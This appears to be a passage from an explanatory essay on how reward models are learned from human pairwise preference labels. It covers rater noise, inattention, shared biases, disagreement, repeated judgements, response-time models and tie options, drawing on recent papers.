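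The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in every case. That gap is correct for noisy raters whose errors follow the sigmoid. If the inattentive raters always read properly, they would pick A 90% of the time and the gap would be 2.197. In the divided population, no rater has the mild preference for A that a gap of 0.405 suggests.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help the developer find out what caused the gap. If each label comes from a new rater and nobody records who gave it, any particular sequence with k clicks for A and m for B has probability 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ᵐ in all four cases, so no statistical method can tell the cases apart. More labels only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.81 with 100 labels, and from 0.401 to 0.409 with a million.

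Comparisons with other answers provide slightly more information. Suppose 60% of clicks also favour B over a third answer, C. The Bradley-Terry formula adds the two gaps in score and predicts that 69% of clicks will favour A over C. If the inattentive raters follow the formula only when they read the answers, they will pick A over C just 62% of the time, because three quarters of their clicks are random however bad C is. A developer who saw 62% could conclude that the formula didn't fit, but not that inattention was the cause. A divided population could also produce 62%, since the share who firmly prefer A to C could be anything from 20% to 100%.

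### Reward gaps depend on the noise

In the fixed-utility model, with s for the scale of the random errors, the probability is

P(A chosen) = F((u_A − u_B) / s)

Doubling both the utility gap and the errors leaves this probability unchanged. If F is the sigmoid, a 60% share fits a utility gap of 0.405 when the noise scale s is 1, and 4.05 when s is 10. Comparisons therefore identify differences between rewards only relative to the noise.

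This does no harm if the noise is the same everywhere. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the finished model as halving β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and developers adjust β anyway.

A reward model trained on forced choices can misjudge differences in quality when some questions are harder to judge than others. Suppose a legal question and a recipe request each have two answers, one better than the other by 1 unit of utility, but raters' errors are five times as large for the legal question. Raters pick the better legal answer 55% of the time and the better recipe 73% of the time, so the reward model learns gaps of 0.2 and 1. With β = 0.1, two answers that were equally likely before training would end up at odds of about 7 to 1 for the legal question and 22,000 to 1 for the recipe. Training would favor the better recipe much more strongly than the better legal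 answer, although the difference in quality is the same.

The inferred gap also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Replacing the sigmoid with normally distributed errors of the same spread changes the gap for a 60% share only slightly, from 0.405 to 0.460. A tremble model, in which raters always know which answer is better but sometimes click at random, makes a much bigger difference. If they click at random 80% of the time, they will pick the better answer 60% of the time whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the labels contain no information about the size of the gap.

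If all raters agree on which answer is better and their errors are equally likely in either direction, the labels still show the right order. The labels can fail to show even this order when raters share a bias or disagree with one another.

### A model of attention

Research on how to pay raters often uses a simple model of attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest:

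P(click on A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose a rater judges a share θ of comparisons carefully, picking A with probability p, and chooses at random between A and B in the rest. If the rater picks A 60% of the time overall, that gives one equation with two unknowns. The result is consistent with θ = 100% and p = 60%, θ = 50% and p = 70%, or θ = 25% and p = 90%. The lowest possible θ is 20%, with p = 100%.

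That last combination also describes the unsure raters in the table, who are sure of A 20% of the time. But they toss a coin because they can't decide, while inattentive raters do so to save effort. A company that treated every coin toss as laziness could withhold a bonus from someone who had read both answers carefully and couldn't choose.

The model also allows for disagreement between people. Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret p as the preference of the whole population and each careful label as a random draw from it. So even if θ were 100%, p wouldn't show whether individuals were noisy or disagreed with each other.

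Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe the same model and an alternative in which low commitment makes every judgement noisier:

P(click on A) = σ(θ(r_A − r_B))

In the alternative model, only the product of θ and the reward gap affects the clicks, so the clicks alone cannot separate the two. The two models also disagree about easy pairs. With θ = 25%, the attention model never predicts that raters will choose the better answer more than 62.5% of the time, while the alternative predicts nearly 100% if the gap is large enough. A developer who wants to estimate commitment from the clicks must first decide which model to assume.

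Golden questions, which are test items mixed in with the ordinary ones, provide some of the missing information. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a highly certain answer and the same format as the rest. Clear questions distinguish careful raters from coin-tossers with fewer items. Careful raters would pick the expected answer 90% of the time on a clear question but only 60% on a close one, while coin-tossers would pick it 50% of the time on both. The difference therefore reaches two standard errors after about 6 clear questions or 100 close ones. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check, which tells people to give a particular answer.

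Golden questions can help distinguish unsure raters from inattentive ones, because someone who reads carefully should get the clear questions right. However, the attention model assumes θ is the same for every pair. A rater who reads carefully until a comparison becomes difficult, then gives up and guesses, would also pass these questions.

### Shared habits for breaking ties

Random clicks make a reward gap smaller but don't reverse it. If unsure raters share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, they can create a gap where none exists.

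In a hypothetical example, raters compare many pairs of answers, each with a longer and a shorter one. They are sure about 60% of the pairs and, because they see no merit in length itself, pick the longer answer in half of those. They are unsure about the other 40%. The figures below are invented, and the last column gives the odds after training for two answers that were equally likely before it, with β = 0.1.

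| When unsure, raters pick | Share for the longer answer | Learned reward for length | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer, by coin toss | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| The longer one 75% of the time | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 60% | 0.405 | 58 to 1 |
| The longer one every time | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70% | 0.847 | 4,800 to 1 |

A mild habit of choosing longer answers can produce the gap of 0.405. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse because it increases the reward model's confidence that people like long answers.

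The reward model may also apply unsure raters' habit of picking the longer answer to pairs on which raters would have been sure. Suppose it scores accuracy and length separately and adds the results. From pairs of equal length, where raters pick the accurate answer 90% of the time, it learns to add 2.197 points for accuracy. From equally accurate pairs that differ by 100 words, where unsure raters pick the longer answer 75% of the time, it learns to add 1.099 points per 100 extra words. If the score keeps rising with length at this rate, an inaccurate answer with 300 extra words will score 3 × 1.099 − 2.197 = 1.1 points more than a short, accurate one. Reinforcement learning would then favour an answer that raters might never choose.

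A reward model scores each answer separately, without information about the answer's position on the screen, so it cannot directly learn a rater's habit of choosing the first one. If the software shuffles the order, the habit only adds noise. But if one model's answers always appear first, the reward model will learn to reward whatever is distinctive about them, such as their tone or formatting.

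Shuffling the order of the answers can't remove a habit of choosing by length, because an answer has the same length wherever it appears. A developer could pair answers of similar length, but raters might then choose by something else, such as the more confident tone. Checking how often raters agree won't reveal the habit, because raters who share it agree more.

### Whether forced choices make rational people look irrational

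Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a forced choice can make a fully rational person look irrational. They are interested in when an AI assistant should let a person make the final decision. The assistant can act immediately, do nothing or defer to the person, who can then accept its proposal or switch it off. Their argument runs as follows:

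1. A person may judge options by several standards and have no fixed way of trading one off against another. If each option is better by a different standard, the person may find them incomparable.
2. When forced to choose, the person gives each standard a weight. These weights vary somewhat from one occasion to the next.
3. The person therefore sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other. An assistant that assumes a single, fixed utility will interpret this as error.
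4. An assistant that is certain what the person wants, and also thinks the person makes errors, will do better by acting than by deferring.

For example, if the assistant is certain that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and expects the person to pick A 76% of the time, deferring is worth 0.76 on average and acting is worth 1.

To see how much varying weights affect choices, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be one option's advantages over the other by two standards. Benavoli and colleagues show that, when the weights vary only a little,

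P(the option is chosen) ≈ Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|))

where t is the average weight on the first standard, τ measures how much that weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take t = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and the replies to the short-story writer. Compared with the blunt reply, the kind one is 3 points worse on accuracy and 4 points better on kindness, and the person picks it 76% of the time. As in the random-preference model, the person picks the improved version of the kind reply over the original essentially every time, because that choice involves no trade-off.

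The argument depends on what counts as rational. Benavoli and colleagues note that such a person is consistent whenever there is no trade-off. But suppose this person can swap the kind reply for the blunt one, then swap the blunt one for a slightly less accurate version of the kind one. With the same numbers, they would make both swaps about 12% of the time and end up with a worse reply than they started with. Someone who remembered the original reply could avoid this, so the example isn't decisive, but "fully rational" is a strong description of someone who might not avoid it.

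People also may not choose this way. Benavoli and colleagues say that other ways of resolving a forced choice have the same effect, but the rater who always picks the longer cover letter is a counterexample. The Nottingham experiment found only a weak link between unsureness and inconsistency, which is another reason to doubt that forced choices always produce erratic behaviour.

The conclusion about deferring also requires the assistant to be certain of what the person wants. If it isn't, deferring can still be best, even when the person seems prone to error. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences. When it ignored its own uncertainty, it never deferred. But each simulated person had only one utility, so the simulations don't test the claims about incomparability.

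Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it doesn't let people report incomparability. In their model, allowing such reports means that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting. This is a good reason to offer the option, but forced choices can also contain useful information. Their paper also considers someone with a single utility who can't detect differences smaller than 1. If the true difference is 0.5, this person will always say "both" when allowed. When forced to choose, they will pick the worse option about 36% of the time, according to the paper's noise model. Over many forced choices, the split between their answers shows which option is better and roughly by how much, which can't be learned if they always answer "both".

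### Why anonymous labels can't give an average

When people disagree, a developer might want to train for the average reward across the population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with no information about the raters, a developer can't reliably tell from the labels which answer has the highest average reward.

In one of their examples, 90 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A, giving it a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5. The other 10 find A offensive and give it −10, but also give B 0.5. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 56% of the comparisons even though its average reward is −0.1, well below B's 0.5.

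In a second hypothetical group, everyone mildly prefers A, by 0.242. A again wins 56% of the comparisons, but now it also has the higher average reward. The labels from the two groups have the same distribution, so whichever answer a method ranks first, it will be wrong about one of the groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that a similar problem arises for any continuous choice model with at least two answers and two types of people. No fixed number of anonymous labels can guarantee better-than-chance performance for every population with the same average rewards.

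The formula infers a reward of −10 because members of the minority almost never pick A. The idea that they feel strongly about A comes only from the label "offensive". As with the spelling mistake, raters can choose consistently without having a strong preference, but averaging the rewards would treat consistent choices as strong preferences even if developers knew every rater's type.

With enough data, standard training learns a different ranking, which orders answers by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same reasoning applies to reward models. In the next example, two groups of equal size compare three answers, and each answer's win rate is its average against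 the other two.

| Answer | Reward in group 1 | Reward in group 2 | Average reward | Win rate | Win rate with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

B always has the highest average reward, but it has the highest win rate only when the noise doubles. In a mixed population, the amount of noise can therefore change which answer has the highest win rate, even if it affects everyone equally.

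The ranking can also depend on how often each alternative appears. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, varying how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 of those the top answer changed. These questions had fixed options, so the figures don't measure how often rankings of model answers would change.

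The impossibility result does not apply if the developer has some information about the raters. Even knowing which labels came from the same person helps the developer roughly estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. With enough labels from each type of rater, the developer can train a reward model for each type and average the scores.

Losing this information may matter little in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a set of chatbot answers to simulate three types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average ranking in 89.6% of test cases. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on matched it in 93.9%. Real disagreements may be harder to average than simulated ones about length, but anonymous labels can still be useful even when they don't guarantee the right answer.

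### When choice probabilities are enough

The best reply to these arguments is that a reward model only needs to predict what people will choose. If 60% of people will pick A, then 0.405 is the correct gap, whatever their reasons. Shirali and colleagues accept that defining the goal through choice probabilities may sometimes make more sense, because a single underlying reward may not exist.

This reply works well when the developer wants to predict more choices of the same kind. A company that wants to know which of two answers will win more votes on a public leaderboard can use the votes from earlier comparisons without asking why people cast them. Habits such as picking the longer answer are then part of what the company needs to predict, as long as future voters share them.

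Forced choices are enough when a developer needs only the order of the answers and the errors are symmetrical. For example, a system might generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. It would pick the better answer whether the raters were noisy, unsure or inattentive. Reinforcement learning also depends on the spacing between scores, but the choice probabilities are enough if the noise is equally large on every prompt.

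The reply fails when choice probabilities leave out information the developer could use. If the 60% comes from a divided population, always giving A will disappoint 40% of users, whereas asking users a question first could satisfy nearly all of them. If it comes from unsure raters, it might be better to explain the trade-off between the answers or offer both.

Predicting users' preferences from the labels also fails when users behave differently from raters. Suppose paid raters pick A 90% of the time when they read the answers properly and guess at random when they don't. If they read properly only a quarter of the time, they will pick A 60% of the time. Users who asked the question themselves have more reason to read the answers, and if they always read properly, 90% of them will prefer A. To predict that figure from the labels, the developer would need to know how often the raters were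 paying attention.

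## What repeated judgements and response times add

A developer can learn more from forced choices without changing the question by having some raters judge the same pair twice and using software to record how long each choice takes.

### What a second answer can separate

Suppose every rater picks A over B 60% of the time, independently on each judgement. Two answers from the same rater then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If instead 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, every rater repeats their first answer and the match rate is 100%. Two answers from different raters match 52% of the time in both cases, so only repeated judgements from the same rater can distinguish the two cases.

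The two match rates also measure how much people disagree. If p is one rater's chance of picking A, then

match rate for the same rater − match rate for different raters = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

In the firmly divided group the variance is 0.24, which gives the difference of 48 points. If all raters have the same p, the difference is zero. A few repeats can distinguish these extremes. If five raters who each pick A 60% of the time judged the pair twice, all five would give the same answer both times only about 4% of the time.

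The developer learns much less about unsureness from repeats. Of the four sources of a 60% split described earlier, repeats distinguish only the divided population. The noisy, unsure and inattentive raters all give the same answer twice 52% of the time, because each of their choices is a separate matter of chance. Intermediate match rates are ambiguous too. If 20% of raters are always sure of A and the rest toss a coin, the match rate is 60%. It is also 60% if half the raters pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, although none of those raters is completely consistent.

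Habits can make unsure raters seem certain. A rater who always picks the longer cover letter, for example, will choose the same one both times. Swapping the answers' positions on the second showing exposes a habit of clicking on the left, because that rater will then choose a different answer each time, but it doesn't expose a habit of choosing by length.

The time between the two showings also matters. A rater may remember the first click after a few minutes and repeat it to seem consistent, or may have changed their mind for good reasons after a few weeks. Some people also vary their answers on purpose, as the lottery experiments showed.

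### How often people agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the few studies to report such repeats for model answers.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on personal facts about the participant. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgements.

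| Original judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A rater who picked their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair would make the same choice twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A reward model that always predicted the favoured answer would match 80% of that rater's choices, so a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with themselves.

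The figures fit the idea that people are less consistent when their preference is weak, but the evidence is thin. The 15-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 11 points, even before allowing for all the repeats coming from only ten people. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch, though it is much smaller than a reversal. The scale recorded strength of preference, so nobody knows how many of the 29 slight preferences participants felt unsure about.

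Because of these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" judgements, out of 673 that favoured one answer. Someone who picks their favoured answer about 71% of the time would be expected to have a match rate of 58.6%, so the slight preferences were noisy but probably still informative.

### Whether inconsistent ratings are preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They say researchers have put great effort into combining the views of people who disagree, while assuming that each person had a view to begin with. They propose sorting judgements into four categories, each with its own remedy.

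| Category | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but answered because the task required it | Exclude the judgement or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the task or the instrument failed | Fix the task or screen raters |
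| Genuine preference | The judgement reflects the rater's values or tastes, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The categories matter because they call for different remedies. If a rater prefers A in 75% of contexts because different considerations come to mind, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they think the 75% should not shape the model if the rater has no preference or is responding to the wording.

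Measuring inconsistency requires repeated judgements from the same person, which most preference datasets lack. The researchers used PRISM, in which people score model answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used software to find items with similar meanings, and counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

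Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The typical PRISM participant was inconsistent in 56.4% of cases, which fits an overall rate of 19.9% only if people with many similar items were far more consistent than people with few. The average difference in PRISM was 23.7 points, but four fifths of the differences were below 15, so the rest would have to average about 60. In PluriHarms, the 673 cases came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. A 15-point difference on such a pair may be reasonable.

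The three pairs judged equivalent provide better evidence. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The person's view may have depended on the wording, or they may not have understood the second request.

#### The 44 identical repeats

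Ghafouri and colleagues applied their categories to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One participant scored a model's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and then 1 from the same person, probably because that person hadn't read it carefully the first time.

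The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers didn't ask the participants how they had felt, and decided between a non-attitude and a constructed preference largely by whether the content gave people anything to have a view about. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows mostly from how they defined the categories. The person who scored the greeting may have had a stable view that it was fine without a stable idea of what score to give it.

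That possibility matters because these are scores, whereas most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. If someone's standards shift by 30 points between sessions, their scores for both answers may shift together and stay in the same order. So the PRISM result can't show that the same people would have reversed a pairwise choice.

#### Removing inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, inconsistent people also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of participants gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. When they removed the highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

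The 13 points are the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of removing people.

The gap may also arise partly from how people use the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale could. Removing inconsistent people could therefore remove more lenient or discriminating raters as well as careless ones. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it doesn't show which labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

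They also consider the simpler explanation that the inconsistent people weren't paying attention. They report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that background and personality explained almost none of it. But their tests would miss some problems, such as a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind", because that rater's answers would be perfectly consistent.

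### The drift-diffusion model

Response times need no second showing. Psychologists often analyse them with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence:

1. The evidence starts at zero.
2. It drifts towards A at an average rate v, which represents how much more the rater values A than B. If v is negative, it drifts towards B. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way.
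3. The rater picks A if the evidence reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first.

The barrier a represents caution. A cautious rater waits for more evidence, so their choices are slower and more consistent. If the noise has a standard size of 1, the model implies

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2av, so clicks alone reveal only the product of caution and preference.

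If two raters both pick A 60% of the time, then 2av = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for each, so av is 0.203 and tanh(av) is 0.2.

| Rater | Barrier a | Drift v | Share for A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 1 | 0.203 | 60% | (1/0.203) × 0.2 = 0.99 |
| More cautious | 2 | 0.101 | 60% | (2/0.101) × 0.2 = 3.95 |

The second rater takes four times as long to produce the same labels, because their preference is half as strong and they are twice as cautious. A developer who knew the share and the mean time could calculate v and a, since the share gives av and dividing 2P − 1 by the mean time gives v/a.

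The model can separate preference from caution, but it measures preference only relative to noise, whose size remains unknown. Doubling a rater's drift, barrier and noise together would produce the same choices and response times.

#### Where times help most

With the barrier fixed at 1, the model predicts the following.

| Drift v | Share for A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.987 |
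| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.482 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.250 |

Between the last two rows, the share barely changes but the response time almost halves. Distinguishing a drift of 2 from a drift of 4 by two standard errors would take about 230 choices, but only about 8 response times. Choices are more informative between the first two rows, where about 100 would distinguish a drift of 0.2 from no preference, compared with more than 15,000 response times.

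*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a system that chooses which pairs to show. Response times improved the system's estimates when people had strong preferences but added little when preferences were weak. They are therefore least informative on close pairs, where it would be most useful to know whether a rater is unsure.

### What the response-time methods prove

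A reward model usually sees each pair once, so it can't compute a share and a mean time for every pair. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, solve this with a loss that uses one choice and one time:

loss = t g²/2 − z g

Here t is the time, z is +1 for a click on A and −1 for a click on B, and g is the model's prediction of v/a. The best fit to a click on A is g = 0.5 if the click came after 2 seconds and g = 0.1 if it came after 10. Over many similar pairs, the best g is the average z divided by the average t, which is the same ratio as before. The paper proves that, with a simple linear model of preferences, its measure of error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n judgements.

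Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with a related difficulty. Their method needs an estimate of how long each pair takes on average, and a poor estimate could distort the rewards. With the barrier set to 1, they minimise

[z − (T − t̂) r₀ − r t̂]²

where T is the recorded time, t̂ is the estimated average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap and r is the gap that training adjusts. When r is close to r₀, the terms containing t̂ almost cancel, so mistakes in t̂ do little harm. For linear rewards, they prove that the error of the usual click-only method can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while theirs grows far more slowly.

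#### Recovering an average from anonymous raters

Response times could also get around Shirali and colleagues' result that anonymous choices alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average reward. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that anonymous choices and response times together can identify the average preference, even if each person answers only once. Their proof requires everyone to have the same barrier, but the developer doesn't need to know its value.

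The earlier example of an offensive answer shows why this works. Both groups pick A 56% of the time, but their mean response times differ, assuming a barrier of 0.5 so that drift equals the reward gap.

| Group | Mean time for clicks on A | Mean time for clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 slightly prefer A, 10 find it offensive | 0.245 | 0.200 |
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 0.249 | 0.249 |

The 10 offended people decide about five times as fast as the others, which lowers the average time for B. If everyone had the same drift, the model would predict the same mean time for both answers. The method gives fast clicks more weight than slow ones in the average. It estimates the common barrier from the shortest times, since a high barrier delays even people with strong preferences.

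If the 10 people were just less cautious than the rest, they would also click quickly, and the method could overestimate how strongly they feel. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times for another purpose, to help adapt a reward model to a new person from a few of their choices. In its synthetic tests, models trained without response times did well on people like those in the training data but much worse on people unlike them. Adding response times reduced this drop in performance.

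### Tests on real judgements

Most of these methods have had little or no testing on tasks like rating model answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is an important exception because it used recorded annotation times for pairs of language-model answers.

| Work | Judgements tested | Response times |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulations based on three datasets | Human data used to build the simulations |
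| Sawarni and colleagues | Synthetic choices and choices between images | Simulated |
| Echenique and colleagues, 2025 | Money now or more money later | Human |
| Echenique and colleagues, 2026 | Synthetic choices, and money now or later | Simulated and human |
| *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* | Synthetic choices and one human dataset | Simulated and human |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Synthetic choices and language-model answers | Simulated and human |

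The results with money are encouraging but modest. In the 2025 study, Echenique and colleagues trained a model on 100 choices from each participant and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, better than a model trained on choices alone. In 2026, they pooled 13,793 choices from 98 people and tried to estimate the direction of the group's average preference. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the usual method. Both estimates were close, and the task required participants to read only two sums of money and a delay.

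Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They don't use the drift-diffusion formulas to convert seconds into rewards. They only assume that when the same rater judges two pairs of similar length, the faster judgement probably reflects the stronger preference. Let s₁ be the reward gap for the faster judgement and s₂ the gap for the slower one, each in favour of the answer that the rater chose. Training makes the following probability as large as possible:

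[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

A gap of 1 for the faster judgement and 0.5 for the slower one gives a probability of 0.315. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.225, so the loss is lower when the faster judgement has the larger gap. With only one judgement, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In simulations with small datasets, this method matched the usual one using only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of model answers. They grouped the judgements by rater and text length before comparing response times. Even so, the times were not a useful guide to strength of preference, and the resulting reward models did poorly.

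Agreement between the four raters worked much better. Reward models that used it to estimate the strength of each preference scored 3 percentage points higher than the usual method on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this method matched the usual one with about 30% fewer pairs. But it used four raters' labels for each pair, while the usual method used one, so it didn't reduce the number of labels needed. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

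This one failure doesn't prove that response times are useless. The MultiPref raters also had to judge truthfulness and harmlessness, state the strength of their preference and justify their choice, and the recorded time included all of this. The researchers left out ties, about 26% of the judgements, which may have included many of the slowest decisions. A simpler task that recorded only the time until the first click would be a fairer test.

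### Reading time

Even with a simpler task, response times would still include the time raters take to read the answers. The drift-diffusion model adds this as a separate "non-decision time". Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as constant for pictures, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

Suppose the two raters with mean times of 0.99 and 3.95 each spend another 30 units of time reading, so their totals are 30.99 and 33.95. If the developer didn't subtract the reading time, the estimates of v/a would differ by about 10%, even though the true values differ by a factor of four.

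Subtracting an average reading time from each response time wouldn't remove the variation in reading time between pairs. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 200 words take 100 seconds to read. If a rater's reading time has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the developer would need about 100 judgements for a 2-second difference in decision time to equal two standard errors. Longer answers would also make raters seem less sure, unless the developer compared only pairs of similar length.

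Raters also decide while they read. A rater may reject an answer as soon as they see a false claim in its first line, but take another minute if the same claim is in the last line, even though the answer's quality is the same. Echenique and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which the drift changes with the option a person is looking at, which seems closer to how people compare two texts.

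*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters moved between the prompt and the two answers and estimated which words held their attention. In one example, a rater's gaze settled on an odd claim about mayonnaise as a weapon. Such records could help distinguish a slow reader from someone who has read both answers and keeps going back and forth, though a rater might also go back to check a fact.

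### Slow raters and unsure raters

Even a perfect record of decision time would not show how unsure a rater feels. In the drift-diffusion model, a slow decision means a weak preference or a cautious rater. The model has no separate term for a rater who thinks the choice matters greatly but can't work out which answer is better.

Several raters from earlier examples show how this could mislead a developer. The speeds below are guesses about how such people would behave.

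| Rater | Likely speed | Actual state | What a method based on speed would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots a spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers | Fast | Sure of a weak preference | A strong preference |
| Thinks "Hello" and "Hi" are equally good | Fast | Indifferent | A strong preference |
| Always picks the longer cover letter | Fast | Unsure | A strong preference |
| Compares two replies about a bereavement | Slow | Unsure, but thinks the difference matters | A weak preference |

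Repeated judgements would correct some of these mistakes. If the person who finds "Hello" and "Hi" equally good saw the pair many times and split their clicks evenly, the model would no longer infer a strong preference. But it would then fit the fast, even split with a low barrier, which would misrepresent a considered judgement as carelessness. The rater with the rule about cover letters would still be fast and perfectly consistent, so neither response times nor repeats would reveal any doubt.

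## What raters of language-model answers have been allowed to say

Since 2017, developers have tried letting raters report their doubts through tie buttons, confidence scales and several grades of "better". They usually discarded much of this detail before training, and most of the scales didn't distinguish uncertainty from a slight preference.

### "Tie" and "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues let raters comparing two video clips choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips raters didn't understand or found hard to evaluate. For a task in which a simulated pendulum had to stay upright, the researchers told raters to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen.

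In training, a tie counted as half a win for each clip, which pulled their scores together, but the researchers left "can't tell" comparisons out of the data. This difference makes sense because calling two clips equal requires comparing them, which a rater who can't see the pendulum can't do.

However, "can't tell" still didn't distinguish raters who lacked information from any who had seen everything but couldn't decide. The instructions for the Atari games also asked raters to use "can't tell" as little as possible unless they were truly confused, so some unsure raters probably guessed. For "tie", the instructions mentioned only clips that looked alike, although two clips can look very different and be equally good.

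For the robot tasks, the researchers prevented some doubts by ranking the criteria. Raters comparing two hopping robots had to look first at how far each moved to the right, and consider height only if the distances were roughly equal. A developer can rank criteria this way only after deciding which one matters more.

### A scale of confidence

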